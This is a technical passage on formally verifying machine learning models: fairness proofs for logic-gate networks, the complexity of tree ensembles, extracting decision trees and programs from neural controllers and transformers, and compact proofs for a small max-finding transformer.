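The conditions for all the gates describe the network exactly, with no rounding and no approximation by straight lines.

Kresse and colleagues had the solver compare two copies of the network, as Katz and colleagues did when they tried to prove robustness over all inputs. Their fairness property requires the network to give the same answer for any two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, such as ethnicity, if its confidence about the first person is above a chosen threshold. The robustness property instead lets each numerical feature differ by a few steps while everything else stays the same. They repeated the search to find the lowest threshold at which no possible pair violates the property, which means it holds for everyone the inputs can describe.

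They did this for five tasks based on personal data, such as predicting income or reoffending, with 7 to 16 features. The networks had three layers of 50 to 300 gates each, or at most 900 gates in total. The fairness searches for gender and ethnicity finished within eight hours for all the networks except those for one credit dataset. On that dataset, the searches ran out of time for nearly all networks with more than 100 gates per layer. Adding gates to the last layer, where the solver has to count the true values, slowed verification much more than adding them to earlier layers.

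Some of the proved properties held only because no input met their conditions. This happened on one income task when the numerical features could move by four or five steps, because no input reached the required confidence. Kresse and colleagues checked for such results and marked them.

It isn't clear how much of the success is due to the gates. The tasks have few features, and numerical features have at most 20 steps, which would make verification easier with any verifier. Kresse and colleagues couldn't reproduce the running times of the most similar work on conventional networks, so they left out a direct comparison. They do report that on some of the same tasks, another verifier for conventional networks found counterexamples or ran out of time but never completed a proof.

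*Making Logic Learnable With Neural Networks* (2020), which translates trained networks into logic gates, lists verifiability among the advantages of logic and says that logic "can be more interpretable". In a three-layer gate network, each gate in the last layer depends on at most eight of the true-or-false inputs, through at most seven gates (including itself). A patient reader could work out what one of these last-layer gates does. But the network's answer is a vote among up to 300 of them, and understanding each one doesn't tell the reader how the vote will go.

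### Sending the easy cases to a decision diagram

A binary decision diagram tests one yes-or-no feature of the input at a time, like a decision tree, except that branches can rejoin. Once a network is in this form, a program can quickly check many of its properties, such as whether gender ever changes the result. These checks are fast partly because the difficult computation happens earlier, when the network is converted into a diagram. Brassart and Simon timed this conversion for networks with ten hidden units in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks* (2025). It took 0.02 seconds with 5 inputs, 3.5 seconds with 15, and 45 minutes with 25.

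Brassart and Simon therefore put one or more small networks beside a large one and convert only the small ones. If any small network outputs "yes", so does the whole system. Otherwise the system uses the large network's output and can flag the case for a person to review. In tests on four datasets, a single small network accounted for 75% to 94% of the "yes" outputs, and three small networks accounted for 87% to 97%. The system was as accurate as an ordinary network or slightly less accurate, depending on the dataset.

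The small network made 94% of the "yes" decisions on an income dataset, and proving anything about those decisions requires converting the network first. The dataset has 113 yes-or-no inputs, more than four times as many as in the slowest timed conversion.

The guarantee also covers only approvals. Suppose every small network ignores gender and one of them approves a woman's loan. It would also have approved a man with otherwise identical data, so the system would have too. But if all the small networks reject her application, the large network may refuse her because she is a woman, and the proof doesn't rule this out. The people the system refuses are the most likely to complain of discrimination. Brassart and Simon are working on extending the guarantee to refusals.

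### Which models are hard, and for which question

Checking the robustness of a single decision tree is easy. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of inputs, such as everyone aged 30 to 40 with an income above some amount. A program can visit every leaf, measure how far the given input is from that leaf's box, and keep the shortest distance to a leaf with a different answer. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a method whose running time is proportional to the size of the tree.

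Many practical systems instead use an ensemble, which adds up the outputs of many trees or lets them vote. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) proved in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that deciding whether any input makes such a sum positive is NP-complete. Finding the smallest change to an input that alters an ensemble's answer includes this problem, so it is at least as hard.

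The proof turns each condition of a 3-SAT puzzle into a tree. If there are 13 conditions, each tree outputs 1 when its condition is true and −13 when it is false. If all the conditions are true, the sum is 13. If even one is false, the sum is at most 12 − 13 = −1. So some input gives a positive sum exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Anyone could read any one of the trees, since each checks at most three variables, and their outputs are simply added, but the difficulty lies in how the trees interact.

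This is a worst case, as it was for ReLU networks, and Kantchelian and colleagues' own solver ran in acceptable time on common kinds of ensemble. But *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that, in practice, verification time grew exponentially with model size.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) used results like these to rank types of model. It defines one type as more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is computationally easier to answer for the first type. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to ensembles. The table combines both papers' results for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

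| Question about one input | Single tree | Linear model | ReLU network | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features change the answer? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Do these particular features settle the answer, whatever the others are? | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Is there any set of at most k features that settles it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
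| With these features fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the model. coNP problems are like NP problems, except that the "no" answers are the ones with short evidence. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than problems in either class, and that #P-complete problems, which involve counting solutions, are harder still.

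The table is consistent with the common view that trees and linear models are easier to interpret than neural networks, but the order of trees and linear models depends on the question. Under an unproved assumption, Barceló and colleagues also found that certain networks with 6 layers are easier than similar ones with 36. They don't claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability. The first question in the table is a robustness check, so the ranking is about how easily a program can check a model rather than how well a person can understand it.

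A model can also be readable but hard to check. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to check whether a given set of features settles a model's answer for every input, rather than for one. This is fast for a single decision tree but coNP-complete for a linear model. Suppose a linear model gives applicants points for various features and accepts anyone with at least 1,000. Owning a car is worth one point, so it changes the outcome only if some combination of the other features adds up to exactly 999. With many features worth large and irregular numbers of points, determining whether such a combination exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete.

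How hard the questions are for an ensemble depends more on the number of trees than on their size. An input ends up in one leaf of each tree, so three trees with 100 leaves each give at most 100³, or a million, combinations to check. A hundred trees with two leaves each could give 2¹⁰⁰. Bassan, Amir and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when ease of computation matters. A person might well prefer the hundred tiny trees, since each tests a single condition and together they amount to a list of points. *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that robustness checking is NP-hard even for ensembles of such trees. Linear models are worse than trees in this respect, because combining only two of them makes the first two questions in the table hard.

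### Simple structure as a common cause

Small decision trees are easy to read and easy to verify. This may be because understanding a model helps to verify it, or because simple structure makes reading and verification easier independently. In the second case, an explanation that leaves the structure unchanged would not make the model easier to verify.

For verifiers that work without human help, a model's structure explains the difficulty of verification better than people's understanding of the model does. One way to separate the two is to change one and keep the other fixed. If every feature name in a decision tree for loan applications is replaced with a random code, a reader can no longer tell what the tree is for, but verification takes exactly as long because the verifier never used the names. Relusplitter instead changes a network's structure while preserving its function, which makes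 the proofs harder without changing anyone's understanding.

Some kinds of structure help only the verifier. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) identifies one by examining why tree ensembles are hard to verify. Suppose a feature has the value 11 and an attacker can change it by up to 2. One tree gives the wrong answer if the value falls to 10, and another if it rises above 12. The attacker can make either tree wrong but not both at once, so a program can't check the trees separately and combine the results.

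Calzavara and colleagues therefore trained ensembles in which the thresholds that different trees use for the same feature are always more than twice the attacker's limit apart. The attacker can then never push a feature across the thresholds of two trees, so attacks on different trees change different features and can't interfere with each other. The program finds the smallest change that fools each tree, sorts these changes by size, and checks whether the attacker can combine enough of the smallest ones to win the vote without exceeding the limit. This takes seconds, but spacing the thresholds apart reduces accuracy somewhat and doesn't make a hundred trees any easier to read.

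Sparsity is a better example of a common cause. In a linear model, an attacker who can change every input by up to ε can change the output by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Training against such an attacker shrinks this sum, which tends to set many weights to zero. Xiao and colleagues use this to explain why training for robustness already makes networks somewhat easier to verify. The zeros also leave a reader with fewer connections to follow. Xiao and colleagues observe that many of their methods seem to compress networks into simpler forms, and suggest that accuracy can stay high because most networks are larger than they need to be. The loss of accuracy on photographs suggests a limit to how far networks can be simplified without harming accuracy.

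To design these methods, Xiao and colleagues had to know what slows a verifier down, and Calzavara and colleagues had to know why trees interfere with one another. But this knowledge, like the knowledge behind Reluplex's special treatment of ReLUs, is about whole classes of models, not any particular one. The methods also require control over training, which someone who receives a finished network doesn't have.

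## Networks converted into decision trees and programs

Someone given a finished network can still derive a second system from it, such as a decision tree or short program, that does much the same job and is easier to check.

### Decision trees that imitate neural controllers

A controller is a rule that chooses an action, such as moving a paddle left or right, for each state of a game or machine. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) presented VIPER, a method for turning a neural controller into a decision tree.

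The simplest approach is to fit a tree to a recording of the network's play, but the tree will make a few mistakes, and these lead to states the recording doesn't cover. VIPER solves this problem the same way as an earlier method, DAgger. It lets the current tree play, labels every state the tree reaches with the action the network would have chosen, and trains a new tree on all the examples so far. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree.

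DAgger treats all mistakes alike, although many of them hardly matter. VIPER instead gives each state s the weight

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a).

Here V(s) is the network's expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it takes action a first and then continues as usual. The minimum is over all actions, so the weight is how much expected reward the worst action would lose. In Pong, the paddle can recover from almost any move while the ball is far away, so the weight is close to zero. Just before the ball arrives, a wrong move loses the point, so the weight is high.

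Bastani and colleagues built an example that shows why counting mistakes is misleading. The example resembles a corridor with a prize at the right end and a slightly larger prize in a side passage just before the left end. The best controller walks left and turns into the passage. A controller that always walks left differs from it only at the passage but wins nothing. One that always walks right makes a different choice almost everywhere but wins nearly as much as the best controller. On Atari Pong, the weights also made the trees about ten times smaller, with VIPER needing 769 nodes for a perfect score and DAgger needing 7,967.

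### What the trees made it possible to prove

| Controller | Size of tree | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 nodes | Largest change that leaves the action the same, for five states | Under 3 seconds per state |
| Toy version of Pong | 31 nodes before repair | Never loses, after a repair | Under 5 seconds |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 3 nodes | The pole stays up for the first ten steps | 1.5 seconds |
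| Cart-pole, standing still | 3 nodes, with a formula in each leaf | The system returns to rest after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds |

In the toy version of Pong, a wall replaces the opponent, and the player loses if the ball gets past the paddle. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the tree never loses, however long the game lasts. They only needed to show that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen is always back there within 40 steps, since the same argument then applies again. Each leaf of the tree gives one action for a whole region of states, and the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, so the game follows a set of linear rules, each holding in its own region. They used the Z3 solver to search for a starting state from which the ball would not return in time.

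Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle moves back and forth and may miss it. The tree had played perfectly in tests. The original network did not fail in this situation, so the conversion had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample, found a region where the tree chose a clearly bad action, and added a node at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action there. Lengthening the paddle from 8 to 9 units also solved the problem. After either change, Z3 proved that the controller never loses. Reading the tree helped the researchers repair it, but Z3's proof relied only on the tree's structure.

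The cart-pole task is to balance a pole on a moving cart. The first cart-pole proof covers only ten steps and replaces the true physics with a linear approximation, which is accurate while the pole is nearly upright. In the second proof, Bastani and colleagues wanted to show that the system settles back to rest. Neither the network nor its tree did this, because they were trained only to keep the pole up. Bastani and colleagues therefore trained another tree to imitate a conventional engineering controller, so the second proof doesn't involve a neural network.

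For comparison, they trained a network to play Atari Pong from the same measurements as the tree and used Reluplex to check its robustness at five states. Four of the checks took between 12 and 649 seconds, and the fifth gave no answer within an hour. Network verifiers have become much faster since then, so the advantage of trees is probably smaller now. That advantage also depends on using a single tree, since checking ensembles of trees can be as hard as checking networks.

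Even a single tree can be too large to follow. A tree with 769 nodes, for example, is easy to verify but hard to understand. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) object in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that VIPER lets trees grow without regard to interpretability. People can always list the tests that led to a particular action, but they can't work through a deep tree themselves.

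### Reading a program out of a recurrent network

VIPER uses the network only as a source of examples, without examining its internals. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, instead tried to recover the algorithm a network had learned and write it as Python code. Their method, MIPS, works on recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time and keep a list of numbers, called the hidden state, as memory. At each step, one function computes the new hidden state from the old one and the next input, and another computes the output from the hidden state.

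MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly on a large batch of test examples. The weights of this network usually look random, partly because many different sets of weights give the same behaviour. For example, a network that stores a number and then multiplies it by 6 gives the same outputs as one that stores twice the number and multiplies it by 3. MIPS uses such symmetries to find a version with simpler weights, and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of a whole number. Unlike the symmetries, rounding can change what the network computes.

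MIPS next interprets the hidden states. For many simple tasks, they fall into tight clusters or onto a regular grid. For example, if a hidden value is always 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 or 7.7, the gaps are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 or 5, plus 0.2. MIPS can then treat the network as storing the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5. It records in tables how these numbers change with each input and searches for the shortest formulas that fit the tables.

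Binary addition illustrates the process. The network receives two binary numbers, one pair of digits at a time, starting from the right. Michaud and colleagues plotted 10,000 hidden states and found four clusters, enough to represent two bits. These bits are the digit to output and the digit to carry. Both depend on the number of ones among the old carry and the two new digits.

| Number of ones | Output bit | New carry bit |
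|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

To add 011 and 001 (3 and 1), the network first reads two ones, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The next digits are 1 and 0, which with the carry again make two ones, so it outputs 0 and carries 1. The last digits are both 0, so only the carry is left and the output is 1. The result is 100, or 4. MIPS doesn't know in advance which cluster stands for which pair of bits. It tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. If b is the old carry and c and d are the new digits, that program is

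output = b XOR c XOR d

carry = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0.

This is the method children learn for adding on paper. MIPS produced correct programs for 32 of 62 tasks that a recurrent network had learned perfectly. Some failures occurred because noise in the hidden states put wrong numbers in the tables, and others because the network stored a continuous quantity, as it did when finding the most frequent number in a list. The simplification also made the programs easier to read. One program for adding the last five numbers in a list stored those numbers and summed them, but without the simplification it used constants such as 480 and −187.

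Michaud and colleagues counted a task as solved if the program was right on all the test examples. They did not prove that any program was equivalent to its network. They did translate the addition program into Dafny, a language for verified software, and prove that it correctly adds any two ten-digit binary numbers, but that proof applies only to the program. It would be easy to check whether the network matches the program on this task by running it on all 2²⁰ (about a million) pairs of ten-digit binary numbers. Most tasks that involve lists of whole numbers have far too many inputs to check this way.

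### Which system the proof covers

A proof about an extracted tree or program applies to the original network only if someone also proves that the two are equivalent. Without that second proof, people have to deploy the tree or program in place of the network for the guarantee to hold.

A bound on the difference between the program's output and the network's can sometimes replace full equivalence. If the program's output never exceeds 1.4 and the network's output is always within 0.1 of it, the network's output never exceeds 1.5. This works less well for controllers, because one different action can lead to a different series of states.

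For Atari Pong, the network that VIPER imitated takes images of the screen as input, whereas the tree takes the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle. Deploying the tree would require another program to compute these values from the image, and the robustness results don't cover that program.

Deploying the tree can also worsen performance. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) converted networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves and compared their average scores.

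| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimmer (simulated swimming robot) | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (running on two legs) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (walking on two legs) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees did about as well as the networks on simple tasks and better on LunarLander, but they scored roughly half as much as the networks on the walking and running tasks. A larger tree may lose less. Bastani and colleagues trained a tree for HalfCheetah that scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network it imitated, but the tree had 9,757 nodes, far too many for a person to follow. Ringer and Tokic also pruned their trees to make them easier to read, and the tree for CartPole kept its performance with six leaves. They tested every tree by running it and did not formally prove any of the trees' properties.

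An exact model of the environment makes it possible to limit the loss of performance in advance. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that builds decision trees from such a model, without a neural network. The tool guarantees that the tree's result is within a tolerance ε, chosen by the user, of the best possible result. It does this with Storm, a program that calculates the probability that a system with finitely many states meets a requirement.

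One example is a robot that has to reach a repair site on a hillside without hitting obstacles, but slides downhill in 10% of its moves. The previous version of the tool produced a tree with 33 nodes. Leaving out irrelevant decisions, such as those for places the robot never visits, reduced the tree to 21 nodes with no loss. With a tolerance of 0.001 in the probability of success, 5 nodes were enough. The resulting rule is to go up to the top edge, right to the far side, and then down. For nearly half of the benchmark problems, a tolerance of 0.01 reduced the tree to a single node, which gives the same action everywhere.

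### Checking the network in every state it can reach

If the number of states is small enough, people can check a neural controller directly and avoid the conversion. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, did this with networks whose weights a language model had written as numbers, without any training. The language model decides on a rule and translates it into ReLUs. For a whole number x, for example,

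ReLU(x − 2) − ReLU(x − 3)

is 1 if x is at least 3 and 0 otherwise, so two units can test whether a taxi has at least three units of fuel.

To check a network, a program starts from the initial state, runs the network to get an action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state. Storm then computes the probability that the network meets the requirement. This method treats the network as a black box, but it can prove that a requirement holds because it covers every state the controller can reach, unlike a search through sampled inputs. The largest model had 16,496 states, and the largest networks had two hidden layers of 32 units. In the main experiment, all 18 networks achieved the highest possible probability of success.

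Gross's results also show why a high rate of agreement can't replace a proof of equivalence. One requirement was that a taxi complete two jobs and never carry a passenger while it had less than four units of fuel. In one run, the first network met this requirement with probability 1, even though it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states, because it never reached the states where its mistakes mattered. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes, which raised the share of states with an optimal action to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. Storm detected the failure, and one more round of editing fixed it. A decision tree that agreed with a network in 98% of states could fail in the same way.

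The language model also wrote notes on what the units were supposed to compute, and listed some test states with the action the network should choose in each. One network chose the listed action in only 7 of 15 test states. An explanation may therefore be wrong even if it comes from the system that designed the network. Storm's calculation doesn't depend on such explanations.

### Formulas proved equivalent to networks

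Hara and Watanabe (2026), in *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, proved that formulas extracted from neural networks were equivalent to those networks. The networks compute facts about family trees and graphs (points joined by lines), such as whether a person has a father or whether one point can be reached from another in at most six steps. Each network applies the same small circuit, with at most 12 hidden units, to every person or point, so it works on graphs of any size.

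To extract a formula, the program divides all possible input graphs into cases and calculates a range that is certain to contain the network's output in each case. A finite number of cases covers graphs of every size because the network's counting operations stop at a fixed limit. An output of zero or more means "yes". One network had learned to recognise whether a person has a father. Its output lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for anyone without a father, and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for anyone with one, so it computes exactly the rule "somebody is this person's father". A second program then checks whether the extracted formula is equivalent to the target rule.

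Both proofs succeeded in 96 of 140 attempts, and at least one attempt succeeded for each of the 14 tasks. The proofs also caught errors that tests had missed. In 108 attempts, the network made no mistakes on the test data, but 12 of these networks had no proof. Two of the 12 were supposed to recognise points with one or two outgoing lines, but wrongly required the graph to contain a point that wasn't red as well. Hara and Watanabe exposed the error by constructing graphs with only red points.

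A formula can be equivalent to a network and still be hard to read. For the network that determines whether a point is next to a red one, the program first extracted an exact formula 355,428 characters long, which it later simplified to a short rule. Hara and Watanabe did not test whether people could understand the simplified formulas.

Proving equivalence requires analysing the network over its whole domain, which the conversion was meant to avoid, and so far this has succeeded only for very small networks. Hara and Watanabe's proofs also assume exact arithmetic and ignore rounding errors. The checker needs the target rule in advance, and Hara and Watanabe acknowledge that simply running that rule is a practical alternative to using the network. The main benefit is that once a formula is proved equivalent, every further property proved about it also holds for the network (in exact arithmetic).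 Hara and Watanabe used this to build larger networks from verified ones, for example by combining networks for paths of up to two and up to four steps into one for paths of up to six.

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) goes further in one respect, since its proofs cover runs of any length. It describes how to extract state machines (tables of states and transitions) from trained controllers. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, wrote proofs that these machines match the algorithms the controllers were meant to learn. One of the machines can simulate any Turing machine, a standard model of a general-purpose computer. The evidence that the extracted machines match the trained controllers is weaker. In one experiment, the extracted machine stopped changing after 23 sampled runs, which suggests but doesn't prove that the extraction was complete.

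### Programs in place of transformers

Transformers are harder to convert, partly because they accept texts of many lengths. Researchers have therefore designed programming languages with operations similar to a transformer's. One of these, C-RASP, is based on counting. To check whether brackets are balanced, a C-RASP program counts the opening and closing brackets up to each position. It accepts a text if the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones and the totals are equal at the end. It rejects "][" because the closing brackets outnumber the opening ones at the first position.

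*Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents the first automatic method for verifying transformer programs. The method translates each program into Lustre, a language for embedded systems, which existing verifiers can handle. A verifier can then prove that two programs accept the same texts, however long the texts are, or find a text on which the programs differ. No verifier can settle every case, because the general problem is undecidable.

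Jiang and colleagues used this method to find simpler versions of given programs. A search proposes a program, the verifier compares it with the original, and any text on which the two programs differ becomes a new example for the search. Within a combined limit of 300 seconds, the search and verifier found a program and proved it equivalent to the original for 15 of 18 tasks. Verification took a total of 10 to 91 seconds for each of those 15 tasks. The programs in the paper's appendix have 2 to 20 rules.

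The search finds these programs from examples or from another program, not from trained transformers. Jiang and colleagues call C-RASP a surrogate for transformers because other researchers have conjectured that it can express exactly the tasks that transformers can learn to do on texts of any length. Even if this is true, a given transformer may have learned something else. The transformers that Jiang and colleagues trained on texts of up to 50 characters often did worse on texts of 101 to 150 characters. For tasks like these, it may be better to use the program instead of the transformer.

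Short programs also make it easier to notice a wrong specification. The appendix describes one task as accepting texts that contain at least one "a", but the five-line program printed next to this description accepts texts that contain at least one "b". A verifier that used this program as the specification would prove other programs equivalent to the wrong rule, but a person can spot the mistake by reading the program.

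Researchers can also restrict a transformer before training so that a program can later convert it into code. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) examines networks of this kind, which become readable Python programs. Some of the programs scored 100% on sampled tests but still failed on other inputs. In one task, the readable code made it possible to trace how correct counts led to wrong answers. *Weights to Code* (2026) uses another restricted design, the Discrete Transformer, and extracts programs of 22 to 31 lines for tasks such as adding the last two numbers or simulating a spring. It evaluates them by their error on test data, as Michaud and colleagues did.

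For transformers without such restrictions, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes a method that rewrites a trained transformer as a program and then isolates a small part that is sufficient for the task. The method has worked for small transformers trained on simple algorithms. Researchers have also replaced some attention units in GPT-2, an early language model, with short programs. Methods that prove properties of the trained transformer itself also remain limited to small models.

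## A small transformer that finds the largest number: shorter proofs from understanding

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether understanding a particular network shortens proofs about it, using small transformers that name the largest number in a list. Such a test requires a reverse-engineered network and several proofs of the same property that use different amounts of the resulting explanation of how the network works. Jason Gross, who led the work, is a different person from the Gross who checked the taxi controllers.

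### How the network finds the largest number

The network receives a list of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, scores each of the 64 possible answers, and returns the one with the highest score. It has a single attention layer and no ReLUs. With about 8,300 weights, it is smaller than a single ACAS Xu network. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks of this design from different random starting points, each on less than 2.5% of the possible lists. On average, the networks answer correctly for 99.92% of all lists.

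The network computes its answer at the last position in the list. Information reaches the output in two ways. Attention weights and combines information from all four numbers, and a direct path carries information from the last number alone. Gross and colleagues examined separately how the network distributes its attention, how an attended number affects the output, and what the direct path contributes.

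They found that a number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number, almost regardless of which number comes last. Attention is proportional to the exponential of this score, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller. For the list 50, 12, 47, 3, about 98% of the attention goes to 50 and 2% to 47. If 49 replaces 47, the split is 77% to 23%. Attending to a number raises that number's output score more than any other's. This copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but only 2,401 of the possible lists consist entirely of such numbers. The direct path and the order of the list hardly matter.

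The explanation is therefore short: the network attends to the largest number and copies it to the output.

### What the proofs have to show

There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible lists. The goal is to prove a lower limit b on the network's accuracy, which is the fraction of these lists it answers correctly.

Each proof has two parts. A program computes b from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that b never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A mistaken explanation can therefore make b uselessly low, but it can't make the claim false. Gross and colleagues wrote the arguments on paper, so a computer has checked only the first part of each proof. In *40*, an episode of Filan's podcast (Filan, 2025), Gross said that a proof assistant could check the second. The proofs also leave a gap between exact and rounded arithmetic, which the researchers expect existing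 methods to close.

The written argument is short and applies to every network of this design, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

The proofs also need to account for whatever the explanation leaves out. Researchers often test an explanation by ablation, which means replacing the unexplained parts of a network with something uninformative, such as zeros or averages, and checking whether the behaviour persists. Gross and colleagues instead use "pessimal ablation", which sets the unexplained parts to the values that would do the most harm. Suppose the explained part puts the right answer 5 points ahead of a wrong one, and the unexplained part can change that lead by up to 3 points in either direction. In the worst case, the right answer still wins by 2 points, so researchers can count this list as correct without working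 out what the unexplained part does.

### From 140 trillion operations to two million

The simplest proof is to run the network on every possible list, which requires no understanding of how the network works. This takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations and gives the exact accuracy.

The next proof is called cubic because the number of operations it needs grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. Gross and colleagues used the fact that attention produces a weighted average to prove that if the network is right about certain simple lists, it is also right about more complicated ones. In a simple list, at most one number appears besides the largest and the last. For example, if the network is right about all the simple lists that can be made from the numbers in 50, 12, 30, 3 while keeping 50 as the largest and 3 as the last, then it is also right about the original list.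 The program therefore has to consider only three numbers at a time, which gives fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations. It also assumes the worst about their order, which weakens the guarantee only slightly because order hardly matters. The cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of 95.31% with about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force.

Most of this saving comes from the network's design. The result about simple lists holds for every transformer with one attention layer and nothing else, whatever it has learned. It uses knowledge about a class of networks, as Reluplex's special treatment of ReLUs does. The only fact the proof uses about what these networks learned is that the order of the numbers hardly matters.

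The sub-cubic proofs use more of the explanation. Because numbers well below the largest get almost no attention, these proofs can avoid going through combinations of three numbers. For example, if the largest number is 50 and the gap is 3, the program treats all the numbers up to 47 as one group and assumes that each affects the output as badly as the worst one in the group. If a list contains a number inside the gap, such as 48, the program counts the network's answer as wrong. In the network the researchers studied most closely, the gaps were mostly between 1 and 5, and the proof counted the answers for about 6.9% of all lists as wrong for this reason.

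Considering only two numbers at a time creates another problem, which Gross and colleagues reduce with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose the program needs the lowest possible value of f + g, where y is 0 or 1, z is −1 or 1, and

f = 10 if y = 0, and 0 if y = 1

g = z if y = 0, and 10 + z if y = 1.

The true minimum is 9, because one of the two functions always contributes 10 and z takes away at most 1. If the program minimises f and g separately, it gets 0 for f (at y = 1) and −1 for g (at y = 0). The total of −1 is far too low, because y can't be both 0 and 1.

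The program splits g into its average over z, which is 0 or 10 depending on y, and the remainder, which is z. It adds the average to f before minimising. This sum is 10 for both values of y, and the minimum of the remainder is −1, so the two minimums add up to 9, which is the true minimum.

In the real proofs, f also depends on a third variable, x, and each variable can take up to 64 values. Going through every combination of x, y and z would take 262,144 steps, but going through the pairs (x, y) and (y, z) takes only 8,192. The resulting lower limit is valid whatever f and g are, but it is good only if g varies little with z. The explanation implies that the last number in the list hardly affects attention, so the researchers average over it. This raises the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%.

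| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without the mean+diff trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2²² | 67.5% | 2¹² |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2¹² |

The figures are averages over the 151 networks, with operations and dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two. The last two proofs use the explanation of attention most fully. The attention scores form a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the network might attend to. The last number hardly affects the scores, so the rows are nearly identical and one row describes most of the table. This main pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next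 strongest.

These two proofs need about as many operations as the ordinary sub-cubic proof, so the extra understanding didn't help at this size. It would reduce the number of operations more in a network with more possible values, but only for attention, because Gross and colleagues found no efficient way to handle the copying step. The proof method matters more as the number of values grows. With 50,000 values, about as many as a language model has tokens, there are 50,000 times as many combinations of three as of two.

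The proofs also work for longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained 604 more networks, some of them on lists of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. Checking all lists of 20 numbers by brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4%. Sampling suggests that the true accuracy is about 99.5%. This is clear evidence that a proof can cover far too many inputs to check one by one, but again this is mostly because of the theorem about the design.

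Each proof divides the lists into groups and checks each group separately, so people can see which groups it covers. Without that information, a guarantee of 88.4% would be of little use for safety, because the failures could be anywhere in the domain. People can also give more weight to groups whose lists are more common or more important.

### Do shorter proofs need more understanding?

Gross and colleagues measure how much understanding a proof uses by its unexplained dimensionality, the number of values that the explanation leaves open and the program has to take from the network. Brute force treats the network as a black box that could give any 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ lists, leaving 64⁵ = 2³⁰ values open. The cubic proof needs only the entries of a few tables, the largest of which are 64 by 64, or about 2¹⁴ values in total.

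Among the 102 proof strategies the researchers compared, those with fewer unexplained dimensions tended to be shorter. They call this correlation suggestive. It should be treated with caution because all but two of the strategies are variants of the sub-cubic proof, made by combining ten ways of handling one step with five ways of handling another and two of a third. The 151 networks are also similar, since they share one design and one task and all learned much the same method.

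Part of the result may also follow from how the measure is defined. A program that has to look up fewer values will usually perform fewer operations, even if nobody understands why those values are enough. The finding is therefore about how much the proof compresses the network, and a proof could do that using a pattern nobody has noticed.

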